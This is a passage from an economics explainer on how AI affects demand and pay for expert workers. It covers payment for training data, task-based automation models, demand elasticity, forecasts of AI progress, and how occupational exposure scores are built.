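Selling data can also pay well and still reduce demand for the seller's work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, where a customer can buy a photographer's picture or prompt an AI that the platform trained on photographers' pictures. There are two creators, one of whom makes better pictures. Customers differ in taste, and the AI can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another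 for the AI's. Creators get a share of their own sales, and a creator who can't cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her.

The table works through one of the paper's examples, in which creators get 30 percent, using 1,000 customers and prices in dollars.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
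| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,500 | $3,700 | $9,000 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,000 | $500 | $7,600 |

Without payment for data, the weaker creator's only income is the $500 from her sales, which just covers her costs. If the platform raised the price of creators' pictures any further, she would lose customers and leave, and the AI would get worse without her data. The platform would lose more from that than it could gain from the higher price, so it keeps the price low enough for her pictures to sell.

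Now suppose the law requires the platform to share 30 percent of its AI revenue equally between the creators who supply data. The weaker creator's share is $7,600, many times her costs. She stays even if nobody buys her pictures, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures to $62.50, and most customers switch to the AI, where the platform charges the most they are willing to pay. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, and only the price of human work has changed.

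As the AI improves, the creators' sales eventually fall to zero if the platform pays for data, but stay the same if it doesn't. Customers are worse off when the platform pays, because human pictures cost more. In this example the platform earns less too (about $38,900, compared with $42,900 without payment), so it would pay for data only if it had to.

The weaker creator earns 15 times as much when the platform pays for data, while Ana gets only 1.5 for hers. This is partly because the creators don't bargain, and a fixed rule splits the money equally between them. Their AI also needs both creators' pictures to attract any customers at these prices, whereas the bookkeeping AI reaches 8 without Ana. If the rule paid according to what each creator's pictures add to the AI, and the weaker creator's added little, her share might no longer cover her costs.

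Luo and colleagues have no data from a real platform, so the size of the effect is unknown. But their result shows that a creator's income and the demand for her work can move in opposite directions. A count of working photographers might not reveal this, because the weaker creator is still on the platform and earning well.

### The codifier's curse

Neither model covers an expert who supplies training data just by checking the AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call her problem the "codifier's curse". In their model, the knowledge available to AI grows through research and "tacit extraction". Extraction equals the hours people spend on judgement and checking, multiplied by a capture rate, which is how efficiently software records what they do. It doesn't depend on whether anyone agreed to supply data.

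Suppose 1,000 lawyers each spend 500 hours a year correcting AI drafts, and the software captures a tenth of the expertise they apply. Developers gain the equivalent of 50,000 hours of expertise a year. If one lawyer stops, that total falls by 50 hours.

Catalini and colleagues argue that experts earn a premium for unusual cases, but each case they solve and log becomes an example the next model can learn from. Each expert accepts the fee because someone else will if she doesn't, even though experts as a group would do better to withhold these examples. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Ana and Ben face a mild version under individual ownership. If Ben sells, Ana gets 1.5 by selling and 0.5 by refusing. If he refuses, she gets 4.5 either way. Neither can do better by refusing,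 so both sell and get 1.5 instead of the 4.5 they would each get if both refused.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that the automation of experts proceeds "inevitably", but their equation doesn't establish that. They do not measure the capture rate, and the equation assumes that the thousandth correction of the same mistake adds as much as the first and that knowledge never goes out of date. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) assumes instead that codified expertise stays current only while experts keep practising, because the tasks keep changing. It argues that models can practise without people only where checking is easy, as with code. If that is right, the curse should be strongest in slow-changing fields where mistakes show up quickly.

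### Other employers

In this example, Ana and Ben have only one possible employer. In a real town, other firms also need bookkeepers, and if only the firm that recorded Ana has the AI, the other firms' offers limit how far her pay can fall. That limit disappears if a vendor sells every employer an AI trained on bookkeepers from many firms, because an empty post then produces 10 at every firm.

A vendor also weakens joint ownership, because if Ana and Ben refuse together, their firm can buy an AI that learned from another firm's staff. A union would have the power that the model gives it only if it included everyone whose records could replace its members' records. Catalini and colleagues describe the experts' situation as global and uncoordinated, which fits bookkeepers or programmers better than a profession with national licences and local rules.

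Unions have so far made more progress on rules about how employers use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the 2023 agreement of the Writers Guild of America, under which studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, or require writers to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won consent and payment for digital replicas. But the writers' agreement left open whether studios may train models on writers' work, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). This difference fits the substitutes argument, since a studio can't easily replace one actor's face with another's, while one script is much like another as training data, but two agreements are too few to test the argument.

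Rules about how AI is used protect a writer's credit no matter whose scripts the model learned from, so they don't depend on anyone withholding data.

### How replaceable one expert's data is

The assumption that data are substitutes is a good one for published text. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) says it is well established that a single work in a huge training collection often adds almost nothing, and warns that licensing each work separately may therefore fail. The paper says there is more room for bargaining over whole collections or categories of work.

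A firm's internal records may be different, because they concern its own customers and rules and go out of date. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) models firms that keep needing fresh data from workers, so workers stay valuable both for what they produce and for the data they generate. In simulations of the next 20 years, unemployment stays below 6.5 percent in the long run even if AI becomes 90 percent cheaper to adopt and nine times as much work is exposed to it.

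Chequer and colleagues also linked a US Census survey of firms to tax records. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, wages of workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations grew 2 to 3 percent more than those of other workers at the same firm. But at shrinking firms, exposed workers lost out by roughly 6 to 7 percent. Most of this adoption came before ChatGPT, and they caution that their data may not capture the effects of modern models.

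Their model shows a weakness in the two-year model, which ends before the firm needs any new records. With a third year, Ana could also bargain over what she will teach the AI next. But a firm that always needs data from bookkeepers doesn't need it from Ana in particular. Labour as a whole can complement AI while each worker remains easy to replace as a supplier of data. In that case most people would keep their jobs, but an individual would still gain little by refusing to share data.

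### Work that developers already have

Cullen and colleagues also assume that the AI is useless without the workers' records. But a firm can already license a model that learned from published work. Suppose such a model produces 5 in an empty post before Ana and Ben have shared anything. If they keep their records to themselves, each earns half of 9 − 5, which is 2, instead of 4.5. If they sell jointly, the firm could produce 10 of the 20 without them, so together they get half of the remaining 10, or 2.5 each. Joint ownership still brings each of them 0.5 more than withholding, but no agreement between them can recover the 2.5 that each has already lost.

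The photographers' case also changes when creators can't take back their data. Luo and colleagues point out that if a platform keeps permanent rights to old pictures, a creator's departure harms it less, so it has less reason to protect her sales when it doesn't pay for data. She would then lose her customers with or without payment, so paying her would reduce her sales by less than the table shows. This strengthens the case for compensation where developers have already collected the work.

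*Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a 2018 economics paper, proposed a "data labor movement" as a counterweight to the companies that were getting people's data for free. Such a movement would mostly come too late for work that writers and programmers have already published, but they can still bargain over new work or rules on how employers use the models. Litigators and accountants publish much less of their work, so they have more left to bargain with.

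## When automating tasks lowers demand for an occupation

An AI that can do part of a bookkeeper's job weakens her bargaining position, but her employer may still want more bookkeepers, because cheaper bookkeeping can bring in new customers and people still have to do the work the AI can't.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks that either people or capital can do, where capital includes software. Making a shirt, for instance, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. To work out what automation does to the demand for labour, they split the wage bill (the total that employers pay their workers) into two parts:

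wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in. The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers.

Automation lowers the labour share because machines take over tasks that people did. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect, because it makes production cheaper, which raises value added and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks.

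Suppose a city's accounting firms have a value added of $100 million and pay $60 million of it to staff. If AI takes over enough tasks to cut the labour share to 45 percent, value added has to grow by a third, to $133 million, for the firms to spend as much on staff as before. If it grows by only 10 percent, the wage bill falls to $49.5 million.

The productivity effect is larger when automation saves more money. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about "so-so technologies", which replace workers but save little, than about brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff even though most people consider it poor. By the same reasoning, experts are better placed than low-paid workers, because replacing an hour of expensive work saves more.

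New tasks that people do better than machines raise both value added and the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect raised or lowered the US wage bill per person.

| Change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

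New tasks offset automation almost exactly in the first period but offset only half of it in the second. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe tasks directly, so they inferred automation wherever an industry's labour share fell by more than the prices of labour and capital would explain. A weakening of trade unions, for example, could therefore look like automation in their data.

Even when new tasks make up for work lost to automation, they may go to other people. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms mechanised, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. Demand for labour in the whole economy still rose, mostly because factories were growing, but this did little for farmhands who stayed on the farm. The same could happen to lawyers if the new work AI creates goes to the engineers who maintain legal software.

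### How buyers respond to a lower price

Whether automating tasks lowers demand for a single occupation depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose a law firm's only cost is its lawyers' time, and it charges clients exactly that cost. AI removes a share *s* of the hours that go into each brief.

1. Each brief now takes (1 − *s*) times as many hours as before.
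2. Because hours are the only cost, the price is also multiplied by (1 − *s*).
3. With a price elasticity of *e*, the number of briefs that clients order is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−*e*).
4. Total hours are the number of briefs times the hours per brief, so the demand for lawyers is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*).

If AI halves the hours a brief takes and the elasticity is 0.5, demand for lawyers falls by 29 percent. At an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, because clients spend as much on briefs as before, and at 2 it doubles. In the earlier example, where a brief went from ten hours to five and clients ordered three times as many, the elasticity was about 1.6.

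People often call the case above 1 the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that clients get the full saving. In each column of the next table, AI halves the lawyers' hours per brief.

| Price elasticity | Clients get the full saving | The firm keeps half the saving | AI costs a fifth of the old price |
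|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% | −40% |
| 1 | 0% | −33% | −29% |
| 2 | +100% | −11% | +2% |

The middle column also describes a business that passes on the full saving but whose wages are only half of its costs. The last column is a mild version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technology. If the AI cost 45 percent of the old price, almost as much as the lawyers it replaced, demand for lawyers would fall by 45 percent even at an elasticity of 2.

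The elasticity of demand can also change as the price falls. Suppose it is 2 the first time AI halves the hours per brief and 0.5 for each later halving, because clients by then have nearly all the briefs they want. The first halving doubles employment, and the second reduces it to 1.4 times its original level. The third returns it to its original level, and the fourth leaves it 29 percent lower. An economist who studied only the first halving would conclude that AI creates jobs for lawyers and would miss the later decline.

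The formula also holds hourly pay fixed. In practice, some lawyers would accept less money when demand falls, so part of the loss would come as lower pay instead of lost jobs. The formula assumes, too, that clients keep going to law firms, but someone who writes her own lease with a chatbot pays the firm nothing, even if the firm's leases have become cheaper.

A further assumption is that people, rather than more AI, get the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. An elasticity above 1 is not enough to protect employment in this simulation. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.7 points at 4, while at 8 the change is too small to tell from chance. AI does about a third of the work in every case. The AI applicants fill new positions when firms can grow a lot, and replace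 existing workers when firms can't.

At an elasticity of 1.5, on average 21.6 fewer people have jobs, 13 of them because firms offer fewer openings. Firms also dismiss 22 people, but most of these find work again. At an elasticity of 2, dismissals account for the larger part of the loss. These numbers come from a simulation, not from data about real firms, so they are best read as a warning that the break-even elasticity may be well above 1.

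### What is known about elasticities

Very little is known about how demand for professional services responds to price. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that economists have detailed price elasticities for groceries but none for most of the work that AI could make cheaper.

Terms.Law's *The Question Every Lawyer Should Be Asking* gives an elasticity of about 0.4 for legal services as a whole, citing a 1975 paper by Mabry. At 0.4, halving the hours per case would cut the demand for lawyers by 34 percent. It also suggests, without giving a source, 0.2 to 0.4 for the defence of serious criminal charges and 0.5 to 0.9 for ordinary commercial contracts. These ranges are plausible, since someone facing prison will pay almost any price for a defence and has no use for a second one.

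An estimate from 1975 can't show what happens when the price falls by 90 percent, though. Many people with a small claim or a landlord dispute never hire a lawyer because the fee would be larger than the money at stake. Some of them would hire one at a tenth of the price, but the small price differences seen in the past may not show how many.

AI companies have better data on demand for their own product. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared tasks that businesses gave to Anthropic's model Claude through its programming interface. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 percent more had 0.29 percent less use. This preliminary figure measures how firms respond to the price of AI, not how their clients would respond to cheaper contracts, so it does not belong in the formula above.

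The Argument reports that Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, wants a "Manhattan Project" for more real-time economic data. Until someone collects prices and quantities for professional work, anyone who forecasts employment from the tasks AI can do is guessing at the elasticity of demand, usually without saying so.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Sorting documents requires much less training than planning a cross-examination, and it matters which of them AI removes. The formula doesn't account for this because it counts every hour of a lawyer's work the same.

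Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, observe that an occupation bundles hard and easy tasks, and that each worker must be able to do all the tasks machines don't. Skill in the hard tasks earns higher pay and keeps people who lack it out of the occupation. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

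Their main example compares two office jobs that computers changed at about the same time. Computers took over bookkeepers' routine work, such as recording transactions, and left them the problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks instead lost the difficult part of their work, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking shelves.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
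|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 percent, compared with roughly a quarter for all workers, while almost a third of bookkeeping jobs disappeared.

To test the idea on 303 US occupations, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks each had lost and gained between 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match official task descriptions from the two years that meant the same thing in different words. They counted a 1977 task with no 2018 match as removed, such as file clerks punching cards, and a 2018 task with no 1977 match as added.

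They scored how much expertise a task needs by the words in its description, on the theory that writers use rare, specialised words only when they have to. For example, "conduit" suggests an electrician's work, while "box" could appear in the description of almost any job. Occupations with higher scores pay more, even among workers with similar education. The method works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions include vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

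They then compared the changes with pay and employment in 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew about 1.8 percent more and its employment about 5 percent less over that decade. Separately, an occupation whose number of tasks grew by 10 percent gained about 14 percent in employment and 3 percent in pay.

The pattern fits the theory, but the change in expertise alone accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. Autor and Thompson also couldn't determine whether average pay rose because the same people earned more or because less skilled workers left. If it was mostly because less skilled workers left, bookkeepers' average pay rose for the same reason as lawyers' did in the earlier example of the city that stopped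 hiring graduates.

Employers may also have needed fewer bookkeepers once software made the work faster, because a company needs only one set of accounts. Autor and Thompson rule out this simpler explanation in their model by assuming a price elasticity of demand above 1, but they acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. For professions like law, where the only available estimate of that elasticity is far below 1, saturated demand deserves at least as much weight as their own explanation.

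If the theory is right, the effect on experts depends on what they teach the AI. Software that reviews documents removes one of the easier tasks in a law firm, which should leave fewer, better-paid lawyers and shut out beginners. A lawyer who writes rubrics for Mercor is teaching the AI harder tasks, since those tend to be the ones it can't do. If the model learns them, more people could do legal work, and her own skill would be worth less even if employment in the field grew.

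### Easier entry, lower pay

Language models can also make a task easier without taking it over. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, build on Autor and Thompson's theory to study this. With an AI assistant, for example, a nurse practitioner might do part of a diagnosis that used to need a physician, and a paralegal might draft documents that used to need an attorney. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's account, an expert's pay rises if productivity gains push it up more than newly qualified competitors push it down.

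An occupation can grow while its members earn less. Suppose AI lets each lawyer handle 20 percent more cases and the price elasticity of demand is 2. By the earlier formula, firms would want 20 percent more lawyers at the current rate of pay. If the number of lawyers grows by 20 percent, pay stays the same. If it can't grow at all, pay rises by about 10 percent. If AI makes the job so much easier that the number of lawyers grows by 40 percent, pay has to fall by about 7 percent before firms will hire them all. Employment statistics would then show growth, even though lawyers who qualified before AI had taken a pay cut.

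Hosseini and Lichtinger asked language models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks needs, with and without an AI assistant. They used the ratings to estimate how many more people could do each of 923 jobs with AI. The number of potential newcomers rises with the difficulty of the job, then drops sharply for the hardest jobs, which few people are close to being able to do even with help. In their calculations, workers in the upper middle of the pay scale become much more productive but lose part of the premium they earned for being scarce. Those at the top become more productive and face little new competition, so their pay rises sharply. Overall, the productivity gains outweigh the effect of new competition, and pay becomes more unequal between occupations.

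Another version of the model includes only the effect of easier entry and assumes people need time to retrain. In it, highly paid office occupations gain workers and their pay falls. About 80 percent of the change happens within nine years, so a mid-career expert would feel most of it before retiring.

All of this depends on the AI's ratings of how much AI helps, which Hosseini and Lichtinger say are hard to check. They point to a separate study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries after the release of ChatGPT. Advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job needs, but not where automation lowered it. This agrees with the theory about which jobs do better, but it does not show the pay cuts that easier entry should cause.

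Licences also slow entry into an occupation. A paralegal with an excellent AI assistant still can't represent a client in most courts. AI is therefore likely to ease entry into unlicensed work, such as translation or marketing writing, before it eases entry into the work of attorneys, unless lawmakers loosen the rules.

### When one task is left

Many economists expect occupations to survive because AI rarely does all of their tasks. In their book *Messy Jobs*, as described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to go together. Radiologists, for instance, not only read scans but also check patient histories and sign reports. A lawyer who has interviewed a client knows things that belong in the brief, and explaining them all to someone else might take as long as writing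 it.

As long as every case needs some of a lawyer's time, demand for lawyers grows with the number of cases. But an occupation can keep one task and still lose most of its jobs. Say a case takes ten hours and AI takes over nine of them. Clients would have to want ten times as many cases to keep every lawyer busy. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, they want only about three times as many, and 68 percent of the lawyers have no work.

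At an elasticity of 2, the formula gives ten times as many lawyers when AI does 90 percent of the work and a hundred times as many when it does 99 percent, though real demand would run out long before that. When AI does 100 percent, no lawyers are needed, however many cases there are, because each case takes no human time. Employment in a profession could therefore rise until shortly before the profession disappears, so rising employment would not be evidence about whether the profession will survive.

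Something close to this may already have happened on a small scale. Autor and Thompson's data include four occupations, among them telephone operators, that shrank far more than their theory can explain. The theory assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do. Automation seems to have left these occupations with very little work, probably together with foreign competition for the factory jobs among them.

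Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to pay if AI can eventually do every task, given enough computing power. Workers with a particular skill move to whichever of their tasks AI can't do yet. Each time AI takes over a task, their pay may rise or fall, depending on how much the automation saves. They keep a scarcity premium as long as the economy needs a task that only they can do.

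If computing power is plentiful, experts' pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do, and from then on they earn what it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If $30 of computing can replace an hour of a lawyer's time, no client has a reason to pay her more than $30. If computing power is scarce, firms automate the last task only when a computer can do it as cheaply as an expert, so pay changes gradually.

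Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AI, although workers' share of national income would shrink towards zero. This result is for all workers combined, so an expert whose income came mainly from a rare skill could still lose a great deal.

Restrepo's model assumes everyone keeps working at whatever wage results, so the loss appears entirely as lower pay. In reality, a lawyer might quit rather than work for $30 an hour. In the model, people keep doing some work because the economy can grow without more of it and computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Restrepo suggests this could include judicial work, design and customer support. But pay for such work can't exceed the cost of automating it, so these workers' jobs would be better protected than their incomes.

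He leaves out rules that reserve a task for people, such as a requirement that a licensed lawyer sign every court filing. Such a rule would keep people doing that task no matter what AI could do, but if signing takes ten minutes, the work would employ few lawyers unless the number of filings rose enormously.

Teaching AI one more task can raise a profession's pay if other scarce tasks remain, but lower it if that task was the last scarce one. An expert deciding whether to sell her knowledge is unlikely to know in advance which will happen.

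### How soon AI could do every task

In November 2026, two groups published very different forecasts of AI progress. One group was the AI Futures Project, for which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless AI companies or governments deliberately slow down. A few months earlier, the group member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

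Their definition is close to a statement about labour demand, since AI reaches the threshold when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The researchers' own code and papers helped to train these systems, so for this occupation the forecast is close to a yes to the title question. But it rests largely on one estimate, by the evaluation organisation METR, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and its view that AI causes about 80 percent of the speed-up is a guess. AI research is also an unusual occupation because the company that builds the AI employs the researchers and can rearrange its own work.

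Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. In the formula, *s* is the share of labour that firms have removed, which can stay far below the share that AI could remove. A hospital that buys an AI for writing discharge letters still has to decide who checks them and who is liable for a mistake.

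People have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review, but quick adoption by individuals doesn't settle the disagreement. An accountant can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while her firm may take years to change how many accountants it hires. The dispute is over whether AI that beats experts at nearly everything could also reorganise firms. If it could, the delay might shrink to the time that regulators and clients need to trust it. Outside AI research, Kapoor and his co-authors seem more likely to be right about the next few years, because most professions depend on licences, liability and clients that an AI company doesn't control.

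The speed of the change also affects who bears the loss. In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 lawyers, 8 percent leave each year and firms usually replace them with 80 graduates. Suppose AI halves the hours per case and the elasticity is 0.5, so that firms need only 707 lawyers. If they cut hiring to 30 graduates a year, the number of lawyers falls by 50 in the first year and by a little less each year after that, because fewer people leave as the profession shrinks. Firms get down to 707 in about eight years without dismissing anyone, and the whole loss falls on people who never became lawyers. If the change takes a single year, firms would have to dismiss about 210 lawyers even if they hired no graduates.

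## How exposure to language models is scored

A forecast of demand for lawyers or bookkeepers needs a value for *s*, the share of their hours that AI removes. Nobody has measured *s* across occupations, so researchers usually use exposure scores instead, some based on judgements of what AI could do and others on records of its use.

### The 2023 scores, step by step

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and *Science* published a version in 2024. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scores a central input to the debate about the future of work and lists studies that rely on them, including some from Denmark and the United Kingdom.

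Exposure scores are based on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do. A casino cage worker's tasks, for example, include cashing cheques for patrons. The version of O*NET that Eloundou and colleagues used has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger later rated the same number of tasks for expertise.

For each task, raters judged whether a language model would let a worker finish in half the time or less, with a result just as good. "Just as good" meant that whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that the worker had help. The raters chose between three answers:

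- The task is directly exposed if a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time.
- It is exposed with software if the chatbot alone isn't enough, but a program that someone could build on top of it would be.
- It is not exposed if neither would halve the time without a loss of quality.

The raters had to imagine a chatbot of early 2023, which could take in only about 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. Summarising a 50-page contract would therefore have needed extra software, though today's chatbots can read all of it. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

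The researchers collected two sets of ratings. In one, they marked the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated the rest. In the other, GPT-4 rated every task. The people and GPT-4 chose the same answer 66 percent of the time. On the narrower question of whether a chatbot alone was enough, they agreed 81 percent of the time, but chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement because each said yes to only about 15 percent of tasks.

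Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging its tasks' ratings, counting the tasks that O*NET lists as core twice as much as supplemental ones.

### One occupation, three scores

Suppose at first that a paralegal has ten tasks that all count equally. A chatbot alone halves the time for three of them, such as drafting routine letters. Halving the time for four more takes added software, such as a program that finds relevant passages in the firm's files. AI makes no difference to the remaining three, such as delivering exhibits to the courthouse. Her score depends on how far the four software tasks count as exposed.

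| Weight on the four software tasks | Calculation | Score | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 | alpha |
| Half | (3 + 2) ÷ 10 | 0.5 | beta |
| Full | (3 + 4) ÷ 10 | 0.7 | zeta |

Eloundou and colleagues mostly use beta, whose half weight allows for the money and effort the software would take. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) re-rate the O*NET tasks with seven newer models and call this weight a choice that no data can settle.

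The double weight on core tasks matters less, but it can change a score. Suppose the tasks O*NET lists as core are all three unexposed tasks, two of the four software tasks and one of the three chatbot tasks. The paralegal's scores then drop to 0.25, 0.44 and 0.63.

If a paralegal with a score of 0.5 has ten tasks that take equal time, halving the time spent on three of them saves 15 percent of her hours, and halving it on seven saves 35 percent. The score doesn't mean that AI removes half of her hours. Both savings are minimums, because the raters gave the same answer whether AI would save 50 percent of the time on a task or 95 percent, and ignored any saving below 50. If clients get the full saving and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, a cut of 15 to 35 percent in hours per case would lower demand for paralegals by 8 to 19 percent. This assumes that every employer uses AI wherever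 the raters thought it could help.

Using beta, Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half. They did not predict when employers would adopt the technology. The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the weight given to software. Based on human ratings, it falls to 3 percent with the chatbot alone and rises to 49 percent with software counted in full.

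Chatbots can probably now do much of the work that seemed to need extra software in 2023. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a language model play a worker who does each O*NET task with a chatbot's help, and added up the time saved at each step. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of occupations. The human raters of 2023 put 2 percent of occupations at that level with a chatbot alone, and 47 percent with extra software counted in full. The methods differ too much for the exact match to be meaningful.

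### Scores from abilities, surveys and chat logs

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) scores occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. O*NET rates how prevalent and how important each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness, is in each occupation. Survey respondents recruited online rated how closely each ability relates to ten uses of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling. An occupation's score is the average of the survey ratings, weighted by each ability's prevalence and importance in that occupation. To measure exposure to chatbots, the paper uses only the ratings for language modelling.

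Suppose a job draws on only two abilities, oral expression (rated 0.9) and arm-hand steadiness (rated 0.1). If oral expression has three times the weight, the job's score is (3 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4, or 0.7. Telemarketers scored highest, and 14 of the 20 most exposed occupations were college and university teachers, including law professors. Legal services was the most exposed industry. Researchers can update these scores without judging thousands of tasks, but the scores don't show which parts of a law professor's job would change.

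The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, needed scores for countries whose jobs differ from American ones. Its 2025 index draws on Polish labour data and a survey of workers. According to Aix-Marseille University, the ILO compared these with several rounds of discussion among international experts, then built an AI assistant that predicts a score for each task in the international classification of occupations. The index sorts jobs into four levels of exposure. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Generative AI and Jobs* that about 25 percent of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in jobs at the highest level. Clerical and digital jobs are the most exposed.

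For Microsoft's score, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used a language model to match 200,000 anonymised US conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from 2024 to O*NET's list of 332 general work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. They matched what the user wanted and what the AI did separately. If someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's activity is repair and the AI's is explanation.

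An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of usage. Its contribution to an occupation's score is its weight in the occupation, multiplied by the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task and the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity has a quarter of the weight and those shares are 80 percent and 50 percent, it adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.1.

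The resulting score has a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 scores across occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun to use it in its own exposure categories. Surprisingly, lawyers, judges and related workers average 0.17, hardly more than cooks and food preparation workers (0.15) and well below retail sales workers (0.30). The low score for lawyers probably reflects what people asked a free chatbot in 2024 as much as what AI could do for a lawyer. Tomlinson and colleagues trust the score more for comparing occupations than for its absolute level.

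### Anthropic's records of how people use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a similar project run by Anthropic, which sells the models whose use the index records. Its first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Claude to assign a million conversations to the O*NET tasks they most resembled. It reported only totals and left out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five users. About 37 percent of the conversations matched tasks in computing and mathematics, which employ about 4 percent of US workers. In 36 percent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but in only 4 percent had they used it for at least three-quarters.

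Nobody knows whether the users worked in the occupations their questions were matched to. A question about diet counts towards dietitians' tasks whether a dietitian or a patient asked it. This matters for demand because Claude can help a dietitian see more patients, but a patient who asks it may never book an appointment.

The index also divides conversations into automation and what Anthropic calls augmentation, which is complementary use.

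| What the user does | Anthropic's name | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over a whole task | Directive | Automation |
| Reports errors back until the result works | Feedback loop | Automation |
| Refines a draft together with Claude | Task iteration | Complementary use |
| Asks for an explanation | Learning | Complementary use |
| Asks Claude to check finished work | Validation | Complementary use |

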